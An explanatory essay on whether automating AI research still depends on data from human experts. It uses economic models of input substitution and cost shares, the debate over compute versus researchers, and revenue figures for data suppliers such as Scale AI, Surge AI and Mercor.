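# Whether automating AI research still requires data from human experts

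## What human expert data is and how it enters AI research

Human expert data is material that specialists make or check for training or evaluating an AI model. Examples include a chemist's worked solution, a lawyer's choice between two draft contracts, a physician's list of the points a good answer must contain, and a faulty program that a software engineer has packaged with tests showing whether a model repaired it. AI companies buy this material from firms that recruit specialists, and they make some of it themselves.

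The same companies are trying to have AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. If a model can learn research only from people who already do it well, their available time limits how fast automation can come, but if it can learn mostly from its own scored attempts, the limit is something else, such as computing power.

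### How companies train a model, and what experts add

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. The network processes a very large amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it raises the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t in the text.

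OpenAI trained its flagship model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act. The text included crawled web pages, reference works, technical documentation and source code. Specialists wrote much of the useful text in any such collection, but they wrote it for other readers. At this stage a company pays for crawling, licences and filtering, but usually not for experts' time.

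A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or carry out requests. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trains it on the same prediction task using demonstrations, which pair a request with a good response. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of demonstrations at thousands to millions, which is tiny compared with the pretraining text, so each one has to be good. Experts contribute directly by writing the responses, and sometimes every step leading to them.

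In reinforcement learning, the model makes many separate attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the behaviour in higher-scoring attempts more likely. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the algorithm has no difference in scores to learn from.

The score can come from human preferences. People rank pairs of responses, a separate reward model learns to predict their rankings, and the main model then trains against those predictions. Experts are worth paying when a layperson could not tell which of two answers is better. The score can also come from a program, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Tasks that a program can check reliably are called verifiable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using such tasks in the final stage of training the language model Mellum 2. It explains that every prompt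 had an unambiguous automatic check, so training needed no reward model, whose noise could have swamped the training signal. According to Verma's practitioner's manual, *What Broke & Why* (2026), fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and program-checked reinforcement learning teaches judgement.

People still have a role in training even when they don't do the grading, because someone, or some other model, has to think of the tasks and write the checks. Barber and Denain describe this work in a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, for which they questioned 18 people at laboratories and start-ups. A reinforcement learning (RL) environment is a simulated setting, such as a code repository or a working copy of a spreadsheet program, together with the actions a model may take in it. A task adds an instruction and a grader. One of their examples from AI research is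 the nanoGPT speedrun, which involves training a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible and can be graded by training time and a test score. Many tasks cannot be checked this way. For these, an expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that another model uses to score each attempt.

One environment can serve more than one stage of training. Barber and Denain found that laboratories also use a model's successful attempts in an environment as demonstrations for fine-tuning. An expert who builds a good task may therefore supply hundreds of worked solutions without writing any of them.

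### Biology at $100 an hour

In one example of expert data, OpenAI asked scores of biologists with doctorates to compare laboratory methods, available before August 2024, for measuring the effects of many regulatory DNA variants on gene expression. They had to explain how each method measures expression, how it identifies the variants, and what its main strengths and limits are, then recommend one for testing thousands of disease-associated variants on a budget of under $50,000. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* reports, citing one person involved, that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour for such answers and that a question took about two hours on average. At that rate, each answer cost roughly $200. OpenAI put similar questions to specialists in medicine, law, linguistics, computer science and physics.

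Much of what OpenAI was buying is already in review articles. A biologist adds a recommendation about which method should be used with that budget and that many variants, and why. No program can mark that answer right or wrong. A company can train a model on the answer as a demonstration, or it can ask the same biologist for a rubric, with one point for explaining how each method distinguishes the variants and another for recommending one that fits the budget.

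Expert work of this sort has partly replaced cheap labelling. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor, a firm that recruits experts for AI laboratories, dates the change to around 2024. It says that crowdsourced workers used to write simple demonstrations and pick the better of two responses, and that engineers, lawyers, doctors and bankers have since worked in teams on evaluations and environments. Mercor has a commercial interest in this account because it sells expert work, but Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research organisation with no such product, describes the same shift at the labelling company Scale AI. OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure for GPT-6 Astra still lists data that the company created with "experienced professionals" to represent real knowledge work, though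 it gives no quantity. Crowd work also continues. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions platform workers who choose between responses and try to provoke bad behaviour, and only some of that work requires a specialist.

### What does not count as expert data

Two other human contributions are easy to confuse with expert data, and the question of this subject turns on keeping them apart.

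Public human text is one source of human expertise. A machine-learning paper on the open web contains expertise, but its author wrote it to inform colleagues, and it would exist even if no company had ever trained a model. A laboratory could cancel all its contracts with experts and still have access to this text.

Only some of the work done by an AI company's own researchers produces expert data. An engineer who writes thirty debugging tasks for the next model to practise on is producing expert data, while the same engineer inventing a better training algorithm is not. Automation is meant to replace the work of inventing algorithms. Whether it also removes the need for expert-written tasks is a separate question.

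In practice, the same work can be both research labour and a source of expert data. Barber and Denain report that laboratories build some environments in-house partly because they already employ the experts in fields such as AI research. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company may train on data from its employees' use of internal models. Suppose a researcher uses Claude to find and fix a fault in a training run. This is research labour, but the record of the session is also expert data if it goes into the next model's training, even though nobody commissioned it or paid a vendor for it. A laboratory could therefore buy nothing from outside specialists and still have a steady supply of expert data for as long as people do research there.

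### Automating AI research, and parity

Automating AI research means using AI systems to do the work that human researchers and engineers now do to improve AI. Chan and colleagues divide that work into thinking up and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (including writing code and collecting datasets), running them, and analysing the results. Automation ranges from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every step.

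The current state is somewhere in between. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures for the share of its research and development work that its AI systems finished by themselves, with people supervising only in broad outline. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Even so, in its September system card, Anthropic judges its newest model to be well below its human researchers and engineers in capability.

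AI research is already partly automated, so the argument needs a later milestone, and Forethought proposes one called AI-human parity. A company has reached parity when it would make about as much research progress using only its AIs, with no human researchers, as it would using only its human researchers, with no AI developed after 2020. This compares total output, so the AIs don't have to equal people at each skill. Forethought expects that at parity they would be far more numerous, faster and better read than the human staff, but would still need much more data than a person does to learn something new. People would still be useful, and Forethought guesses that humans and AIs together might then achieve about ten times what the humans could alone.

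Under the definition, the company's own researchers stop working, but outside specialists could still be writing training tasks. A company could therefore in principle reach parity years before it stopped needing expert data.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Not enough data" can describe three different shortages, which Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley for the breakdown, separates as follows.

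A shortage of quantity means that a lab needs more of the kind of data it already has. For example, it may have 5,000 tasks in which a model must fix bugs in machine-learning code, and want 50,000 more of the same type and difficulty.

Data is not good enough when it teaches the right skill at too low a level. A capable undergraduate can record how to set up a training experiment with a baseline and a sensible measure of success. An experienced researcher would do it better, perhaps by noticing that a run one hundredth the size could answer the same question. Both records cover experiment design, but collecting more of the undergraduate's records would not bring them up to the researcher's level.

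Data lacks coverage when it does not contain the skill at all. Forethought's example from AI research is research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It says examples of good taste are scarce, while examples of code are abundant. Good taste is rarely recorded because published papers describe the experiments researchers ran but seldom the ones they considered and dropped, or why they dropped them. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, adds other skills of this kind, including coordinating dozens of parallel research agendas and running very large computing clusters. Much of what people know about these skills has never been written down.

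A model can often help with a shortage of quantity by generating variations on tasks it has seen, but it has much less to go on where no sample exists. How much a gap in coverage matters depends on generalisation, the degree to which training on one kind of task improves performance on others. If training a model to fix code also made it better at choosing experiments, nobody would need to collect separate data on how experts choose them. Forethought interprets the evidence so far as showing fairly limited generalisation from reinforcement learning, and warns that if this persists, companies may have to construct data for most parts of the research workflow.

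### Three questions inside the word "necessary"

Someone who says that AI research cannot be automated without human experts may be making any of several claims.

Automating AI research may require new expert data, or the data laboratories have already collected may be enough. If a company ended all its data contracts and stopped its own staff from making more data, it would still have every demonstration, rubric and environment it owned. It would also have its existing models, which can produce synthetic data, meaning training data made by a model instead of a person. OpenAI used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to help train GPT-6 Astra, though those models had presumably learned from earlier expert data. But tasks become less useful as models improve. One researcher told Barber and Denain that once a model passes a task about 70% of the time, a laboratory might discard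 the task and move on to harder ones. If only people can write those harder tasks, the company will continue to need new expert data.

AI systems might need human experts only until they reach parity with them at AI research. Or the need might persist past parity, if each new generation of systems still learned something from people that it could not find out by itself. Evidence about today's training bears mainly on the period before parity, so applying it to the period afterwards requires a further argument.

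A lack of expert data could stop progress or only slow it. Economists call an input essential if output falls to zero without it, however plentiful the other inputs are. Few useful inputs meet that standard. For example, expert data would be worth a great deal of money but not be essential if a laboratory would reach parity in three years with it and in five without it.

Different combinations of these answers produce claims of very different strength. A company's invoices might support the modest claim that new expert data speeds up the approach to parity, but they would provide almost no evidence about the much stronger claim that progress stops without new expert data, even after parity.

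People disagree because they differ on how much data from real human work a learning system needs before its skills carry over to new tasks. According to Transformer, the two camps argue far more about when AI will overcome this obstacle than about whether it will.

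## What an input's share of spending says about whether it is necessary

If a company spends 5% of its research budget on expert data, that gives only limited support to the idea that it could manage without the data. (The figure is illustrative, since laboratories publish little about what they spend.) The support comes from a standard result in economics, that a company buying its inputs sensibly won't spend much on one that adds a lot less than it costs. But this result covers only small changes, and the question of whether AI research can do without human experts concerns large ones, such as losing 90% of the data, or keeping the same amount while computing power grows a hundredfold.

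### Why a cost share measures the effect of a small change

An input's cost share is the fraction of total spending that goes to it. Its output elasticity is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why the two are equal for a company that minimises its costs.

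Suppose the company makes research output R from inputs X₁ to Xₙ, which it buys at prices p₁ to pₙ, and wants to reach some level of output as cheaply as possible. If a dollar spent on chips added more output than a dollar spent on data, the company could move a dollar from data to chips and reach its target for less. It has found the cheapest mix only when the last dollar adds the same amount wherever it goes. In symbols, for every input i,

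pᵢ = μ × ∂R/∂Xᵢ

where ∂R/∂Xᵢ is the extra output from one more unit of input i, and μ is the cost of one more unit of output. Multiplying both sides by Xᵢ gives the spending on input i. Dividing that by total spending makes μ cancel and leaves the cost share:

Sᵢ = pᵢXᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼXⱼ = Xᵢ(∂R/∂Xᵢ) / Σⱼ Xⱼ(∂R/∂Xⱼ)

The last step assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. The denominator then equals R by Euler's theorem, so Sᵢ = (∂R/∂Xᵢ)(Xᵢ/R), which is the output elasticity.

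A company has a budget of $1 billion and spends $50 million of it on data. If it loses 1% of the data, it loses $500,000 worth. If the company was already using the cheapest mix of inputs, it could make up for the loss by spending another $500,000 on chips or staff, which is 0.05% of its budget. So if it does nothing, its output falls by about 0.05%.

Applying this to expert data requires a small extension, because in Cunningham and colleagues' model, R is an index of research effort that combines human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute, while data directly affects the finished model's capabilities. The algebra still works if a company chooses how much data to buy together with its other inputs and with the same goal. However, constant returns are harder to defend for capabilities than for an index whose units the economist can choose. Without constant returns, a 5% share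 of spending means that data accounts for 5% of the improvement from increasing all the inputs together.

### A tenfold cut in data

To extend the analysis from small changes to large ones, we need to know how easily the company can replace data with other inputs. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. If data becomes 1% more expensive relative to the other inputs, a cost-minimising company will reduce its ratio of data to other inputs by σ per cent. Inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements if it is below one.

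The simplest formula with a fixed elasticity of substitution has two inputs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it for computing power and researchers. For data D and a bundle X of everything else, it is

Y/Y₀ = [s(D/D₀)^r + (1 − s)(X/X₀)^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, the subscript 0 marks today's values, s is data's share of spending today, and r determines the elasticity, σ = 1/(1 − r). When σ is one, r is zero and the formula becomes (D/D₀)^s × (X/X₀)^(1−s).

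Cunningham and colleagues give an example with an elasticity of 0.5, in which two necessary processes have computing costs that add up. Making one process extremely cheap still leaves the full cost of the other. Their equation for this has the same form as the one here with r = −1, the value that gives an elasticity of 0.5. An elasticity of zero means fixed proportions, as in a recipe where extra flour is useless without more eggs.

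The table shows how much output falls when a company that spends 5% of its budget on data loses some or all of that data, while its other inputs stay the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | 1% less data | Half the data | A tenth of the data | No data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 3% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.05% | 5% | 31% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 13% | 79% | 100% |
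| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1% | 50% | 90% | 100% |

If the company loses 1% of its data, the first four rows give the same fall in output, because data's share of costs determines it. (With fixed proportions this rule fails even for small changes, since cutting data lowers output by the same percentage, while adding data alone doesn't raise it.) If data is cut tenfold, the fall in output ranges from 7% to 90%, and we couldn't work out which row applies to the company from a single year of its accounts.

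The last column, for a total loss of data, shows when data is essential in the economist's sense, which in this formula is whenever the elasticity is one or less. But at an elasticity of exactly one, the company could lose all but a millionth of its data and still produce half as much as before. An input can therefore be essential in this sense even if a realistic shortage of it does little harm, so I put more weight on the column for a tenfold cut.

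The right elasticity for expert data probably depends on how long the company has to adapt. In the month after its contracts end, it can do little except train longer on the tasks it already has. Given two years, it might build systems that write and check new tasks, and the same cut would then hurt less. The formula also treats data as one uniform quantity, D. A laboratory with plenty of coding tasks but no examples of research taste lacks one kind of data entirely, and the elasticity between that kind and the rest could be far lower than the average.

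### Oil, and the correction for large shocks

Economists have run into the same problem with whole industries. Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem applies to an economy that uses its resources efficiently. If an industry's sales equal 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), a 1% rise in its productivity raises total output by 0.04%. The effect depends only on the industry's size, so it is the same whether or not customers could easily buy something else.

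Oil is the usual reason to doubt that this holds for large shocks. The economics blog post *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (Marginal Revolution, 2017) observes that rapid oil price rises came before almost all US recessions, and that they seem to matter much more than the size of the oil sector would suggest.

Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extend the theorem to large shocks by accounting for what it leaves out, especially the elasticities of substitution and the links between industries. The first correction depends on how the industry's share of spending changes with the shock. If customers can't replace oil, a fall in supply raises its price so much that they spend more on oil in total, and each further lost barrel does more damage than the one before. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that such effects almost triple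 the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output.

For the company that buys data, the corrected approximation is

ln(Y/Y₀) ≈ s·x + ½·r·s(1 − s)·x², where x = ln(D/D₀)

The first term is the prediction from today's share alone, and the second allows for the change in the share. With a tenfold cut and an elasticity of 0.5, the first term gives a loss of 11%, and the two together give 21%. The exact loss is 31%, so the second term improves the estimate but is too small for a change of this size.

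Losing an input can do great damage even if it accounts for a small share of spending, as with oil. But office furniture, which is much easier to do without, also accounts for a small share, so the oil example doesn't show that expert data is like oil.

### Holding data fixed while everything else grows

Unlike an oil shock, which makes one input scarcer, automating AI research makes the other inputs more abundant. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, a company can run many copies of them, and it may also buy more chips. Suppose its other inputs grow a hundredfold while its amount of expert data stays the same. If expert data again starts at 5% of spending, the formula gives these results.

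| Elasticity of substitution | Output multiplies by | Data's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 79 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | nearly 100% |
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 100% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, output can never rise more than twentyfold, however large the other inputs become. The ceiling at this elasticity is one divided by the input's initial share of spending, so a smaller share means a higher ceiling. A hundredfold increase in the other inputs raises output about seventeenfold, which is still enormous but much less than the increase in those inputs might suggest.

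Something similar has happened gradually in the wider economy. When productivity grows quickly in some industries and slowly in others that people still need, spending shifts towards the slow ones, and they hold back overall growth more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi calculate that it reduced the growth of total factor productivity (output per unit of combined inputs) in the United States by 20 percentage points between 1948 and 2014.

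A company would have some warning, because at an elasticity of 0.5, data's share rises from 5% to 34% by the time the other inputs have grown tenfold. But these shares are calculated by valuing data at what one more unit would add, so the rise would appear in the company's accounts only if it had to pay that much for data. If it already owned the data, the extra value would appear as profit.

The supply of data probably wouldn't stay fixed either. If another thousand tasks became very valuable to a company, it would offer experts more money and hire more of them. Cunningham and colleagues think the supply of data for the later stages of training might respond in this way, and that AI systems could help design future training environments. Both would ease the bottleneck, but only AI help with design would reduce the need for people.

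### Why the trend is more telling than the level

A small share today tells us that expert data isn't a severe bottleneck yet, provided that the company is buying it sensibly and at a price that reflects its value. It doesn't tell us what happens after a large change, because every row of both tables starts from the same 5%. The rows do differ in how the share moves. For a cost-minimising company, the ratio of spending on data to spending on everything else is proportional to

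(price of data / price of everything else)^(1 − σ)

Suppose that chips and other inputs become ten times cheaper relative to experts' time. Data's share of spending rises from 5% to 14% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, stays at 5% if it is 1, and falls to 0.5% if it is 2. Baqaee and Farhi's correction includes the change in the share because that change depends on how easily inputs substitute for one another, which can't be inferred from the level of the share alone.

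The trend in data's share of spending is informative only alongside a record of prices or quantities. The share could fall because data has become relatively expensive and companies have found substitutes for it, or because data has become cheap and companies have kept the savings because they don't need much more of it.

The elasticity can change too. In a 2025 essay on whether better algorithms would reduce spending on chips, Epoch AI traced the share of computers in the American economy. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, which suggests that computing was a substitute for other things. After 2000 the share fell while computation kept getting cheaper, which suggests a complement. The essay tentatively attributes the change to saturation, since once everyone who wants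 a phone has one, a cheaper phone mostly saves people money. The trend of the first forty years was a poor guide to the decades that followed, and companies have been buying expert data on a large scale for far less than forty years.

### Two opposite answers for compute and researchers

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate an elasticity of substitution for AI laboratories from this kind of trend. Their inputs were research compute and human researchers, not data, but the attempt shows how much can go wrong with such an estimate.

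Whitfill and Wu wanted the number because it affects how likely an intelligence explosion is, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves faster and faster. Suppose AI researchers multiply while the stock of chips stays the same. If researchers and compute are complements, total research effort hits a ceiling, as output does in the lower rows of the second table. Growth could then explode only if each discovery made the next so much easier that human researchers alone would have set off an explosion, which they find fairly implausible. If the two inputs are substitutes, there is no ceiling and the requirement is much weaker.

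Their method relies on the fact that computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Under the constant-elasticity formula,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/c) + a constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of researchers, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. The elasticity is therefore the slope of a line: how much more compute per researcher the laboratories used as compute became relatively cheaper. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 once they allowed for errors in the underlying data. On that estimate, compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

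A researcher who wants to know whether an idea will work in the largest models may have to test it at close to their size, and those models keep growing. Another version of the estimate therefore replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. In this version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 with data errors). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make researchers and experiments perfect complements.

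Over the period, wages became a smaller part of what the laboratories spent on research, but the interpretation of this shift depends on how compute is priced. The price of a unit of compute fell relative to wages, which makes the shift look like substitution of compute for labour. If the price is instead that of a near-frontier experiment, it rose faster than wages, and the laboratories look like they were paying more for something they couldn't replace.

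Neither number is very reliable. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources. The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one figure, from a press report about OpenAI in 2024, and assumed from it that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout the data, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The two sources may define research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the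 companies knows whether it did. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive.

### Do rising compute budgets refute complementarity?

People debating the intelligence explosion on web forums have argued over the same point. Critics of complementarity say that if compute and researchers were strong complements, companies should have spent a shrinking share of their money on compute as chips got cheaper, and that this has not happened. They also point out that the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while research labour has grown by perhaps three or four. Under strong complementarity, they argue, a gap that large should have made one input a hard bottleneck long ago.

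One reply is to measure compute by the number of useful experiments it allows. If a useful experiment takes about 1% of the compute of a frontier training run, then the number a laboratory can run has grown far less than its compute, and may even have shrunk, because training runs have grown so fast. A company would have to keep raising its compute budget just to run as many useful experiments as before. On this view, rising budgets are what we would expect if the inputs are complements.

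The critics respond with a thought experiment about a company that has OpenAI's chips, but whose staff think ten times more slowly than people do and whose best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. If researchers and experiments were strong complements, this company would have far more compute than it could use, and extra chips would be worth almost nothing. That seems wrong, since the company could still use them to run automated searches or do all its tests at full scale. It would also be a strange coincidence if extra thinking stopped being useful at just the level today's researchers have reached.

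I think the budgets are strong evidence that researchers and raw compute aren't highly complementary, and at least one defender of the bottleneck argument has largely conceded this. They are much weaker evidence against complementarity between researchers and experiments as large as the latest models require.

Expert data has the same problem with units. Companies pay for experts' hours, but what they need may be tasks hard enough for the current model to learn from. If laboratories keep discarding tasks that have become too easy for their models, a useful task could cost more each year even if experts' hourly rate stayed the same. A growing data budget might therefore mean that companies are replacing other inputs with cheap expert labour, or that they are paying more and more for something they can't do without. Even accurate spending figures would not be enough to tell which.

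Experiments inside the companies would help more. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. They also suggest a much cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. One could ask the same question about expert data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has estimated how much progress would slow if spending on expert data were frozen.

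### What the accounts leave out

A company's spending on data can be a poor guide to the data's value, even for small changes. The largest omission is free data, such as expert writing on the public web, whose cost share is close to zero. The rule would imply that a little less of this text would make no difference, which would be true if the company could always collect more of equal quality. Once it has used all the good text there is, a little more might be very valuable, but there is nobody to pay for it. Spending on data also omits the records that a laboratory's own researchers create when they work with its models, because their cost appears under salaries.

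Data, unlike a chip hour, can also be reused. A set of tasks can train this year's model and perhaps next year's. The D in the formula is the whole stock of data that is still useful, while the accounts record only this year's additions. Cutting purchases by nine tenths therefore reduces D by much less than nine tenths, at least at first. The size of the reduction depends on how fast purchases have been growing. If a company triples its purchases every year, the latest year accounts for two thirds of everything it has bought, so skipping that year would leave it with a third of the data it would otherwise have had. If it buys the same amount each year and old tasks stay useful for ten years, skipping a year would leave it with a tenth less data.

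Reuse can also make an input's share of spending understate how necessary the input is. When a vendor sells the same environment to five laboratories, each may pay a fraction of what it cost to make. The environment might be worth its full cost to any one of them, but that laboratory would find this out only if the other four stopped buying.

Inferring an input's value from its share of spending also assumes that companies minimise their costs. Cunningham and colleagues point out that when a company does not, its spending still reflects its beliefs about what each input adds. Those beliefs deserve some weight, because the company can see results that outsiders can't. But companies also face limits that have little to do with an input's value. One critic of Whitfill and Wu's estimate guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output by 50% and that doubling its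 chips would raise it by only 18%, even though the company spends far more on research compute than on wages. If those guesses are right, Anthropic's ratio of wages to compute spending is about nine times too low for a company that minimises its costs. The critic's possible explanations included the difficulty of training and managing new staff quickly, and deals that supply chips at something other than the market price. Spending on expert data can be limited in a similar way, because laboratory staff have to check the quality of the tasks. If they are busy, the company will buy less data than it would like to.

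### Human labour further down the supply chain

Chan and colleagues propose tracking the capital share of AI research spending, which they define as compute costs divided by all research and development costs. A rising share could be a sign that machines are replacing staff, but it could also come from larger training runs, changes in chip prices or waste.

This measure treats a payment to a chip supplier as a payment to capital, but the supplier employs people, and so do the firms that make its equipment. The network-adjusted capital share follows the money further. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) defines it as the part of each dollar spent on a good that ends up paying for the contribution of capital instead of labour, all the way down the supply chain. For a good i,

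κᵢ = kᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼκⱼ

where κᵢ is the network-adjusted share, kᵢ is the fraction of the price that goes directly to the producer's own capital, and aᵢⱼ is the fraction that it spends on inputs from supplier j. Each supplier has a κ of its own, which depends on its suppliers in turn. A value of 100% would mean that machines could make the good, and everything needed to make it, without any paid human work.

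Nothing is close to full automation yet, as measured by the network-adjusted capital share. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI and Stanford, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that, in a sense, nothing has ever been completely automated. He said the network-adjusted capital share for computers and electronic products made in the United States was very stable at about 50%. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's July 2026 update finds much the same. Capital's ordinary share of national income has continued to rise, but the network-adjusted share for electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any sector is below its peak from earlier this century.

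A laboratory that has dismissed all its researchers might spend 95% of its budget on compute and 5% on expert data. Its simple capital share would be 95%. If half of the compute money and a tenth of the data money ultimately went to capital, its network-adjusted share would be only 48%. If robots later took over the whole supply chain for chips, that share would rise to 95.5% but no further, because people would still earn the remaining 4.5% for writing and checking tasks. Such a laboratory could be long past parity and still not be fully automated.

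The network-adjusted share doesn't show how much the laboratory needs those people, because it is 95.5% whether the elasticity of substitution is 2 or 0.5. With an elasticity of 2, the laboratory could drop them and lose about a tenth of its output, but with 0.5, output would eventually fall to zero as the old data lost its use. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar weakness in measures of automation generally. AI research could be almost wholly automated and still be held up by one activity that only people do, and automating that activity might speed up progress dramatically while hardly changing the measures.

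## What AI laboratories spend on expert data

AI laboratories rarely say what they pay for expert data, so most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell it. The two largest known suppliers took in about $2 billion in 2024, and by mid-2026 the industry was selling several billion dollars' worth a year. These sums can exceed the computing cost of the training runs that produce finished models, but they are much smaller than the laboratories' total research spending.

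### What the suppliers earn

The two largest suppliers in 2024 were Surge AI and Scale AI. Surge, which has never taken outside investment and discloses little, reported 2024 revenue of $1.2 billion, according to a company profile by Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm. It has published no newer figure. Bloomberg reported that Scale's 2024 revenue was about $870 million and that the company expected $2 billion in 2025. Zhu and Kang quote both figures in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*.

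Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to company documents seen by The Information. That implies about $361 million for 2025. About 91% of the first-half revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

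Several recruiting companies have entered the same business. Handshake began as a job site for college graduates, and Turing and micro1 began by finding software engineers for other firms.

| Supplier | Period | Revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion | The company, via Contrary Research |
| Scale AI | 2024 | About $870 million | Bloomberg, via Zhu and Kang |
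| Scale AI | 2025 (expected) | $2 billion | Bloomberg, via Zhu and Kang |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $361 million | Calculated from The Information |
| Mercor | First half of 2026 | $614 million | Company documents seen by The Information |
| Handshake | 2026, annualised | Nearly $1 billion | Two unnamed people, via The Information |
| micro1 | August 2026, annualised | $500 million | Contrary Research |
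| Turing | Annualised, undated | About $300 million | The company, via Contrary Research |

No source describes any of these figures as audited, and several suppliers were trying to raise money when their numbers came out.

The annualised figures are usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so for a fast-growing company they are far higher than what customers paid over the past year. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, announced annualised revenue of $500 million in September 2025, but the company's revenue for the whole year was about $361 million. Dzieza and Field (2025) reported in *Feeding the machine*, an article for The Verge, that Handshake's annualised revenue passed $150 million in November 2025. The Information's sources put it at $550 million in January 2026. Either the business more than tripled in about two months or the two figures measure different things.

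Adding up the suppliers' revenues also counts some money twice, because suppliers buy from each other. Dzieza and Field recount that Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Scale's revenue includes everything the laboratories paid it for those engineers' work, even the money it passed on to Mercor, which is counted again in Mercor's revenue.

Some of the revenue comes from non-expert work or from customers other than AI laboratories. Scale's customers have included General Motors, and Surge's have included the US Army. Surge's subsidiary for recruiting workers advertises $25 to $50 an hour for generalists and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance. Nobody has published how much of Surge's revenue comes from generalists' work and how much from specialists'.

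### How much of the money reaches the experts

Mercor's revenue figures include everything customers pay, a large part of which the company passes on to its experts (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The experts receive about two thirds, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's report. Mercor's gross margin, the fraction of revenue left after direct costs such as the experts' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

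On those figures, experts received roughly $410 million of the $614 million. An older estimate is fairly close. Contrary Research reports average pay of $85 an hour in October 2025 and a markup of about 35%, so customers would have paid about $115 an hour, with 74% going to the expert.

At $85 an hour, $410 million buys 4.8 million hours of work, or about 4,800 people working full time for six months. Announcing Mercor's November 2026 funding round in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes that more than five million experts in its network are paid to train frontier models. If all of them had worked in the first half of the year, they would have averaged less than an hour each. The five million figure probably includes everyone who has signed up, since Contrary Research put the number of active contractors at just over 30,000 in October 2025.

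Foody also claims that demand for specialised knowledge compounds as models improve. He gives no revenue figures to support this, and investors had just valued his company, Mercor, at $20 billion partly on that prospect. He says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so some of what laboratories pay for human expertise goes to computing power.

### Estimates of total spending

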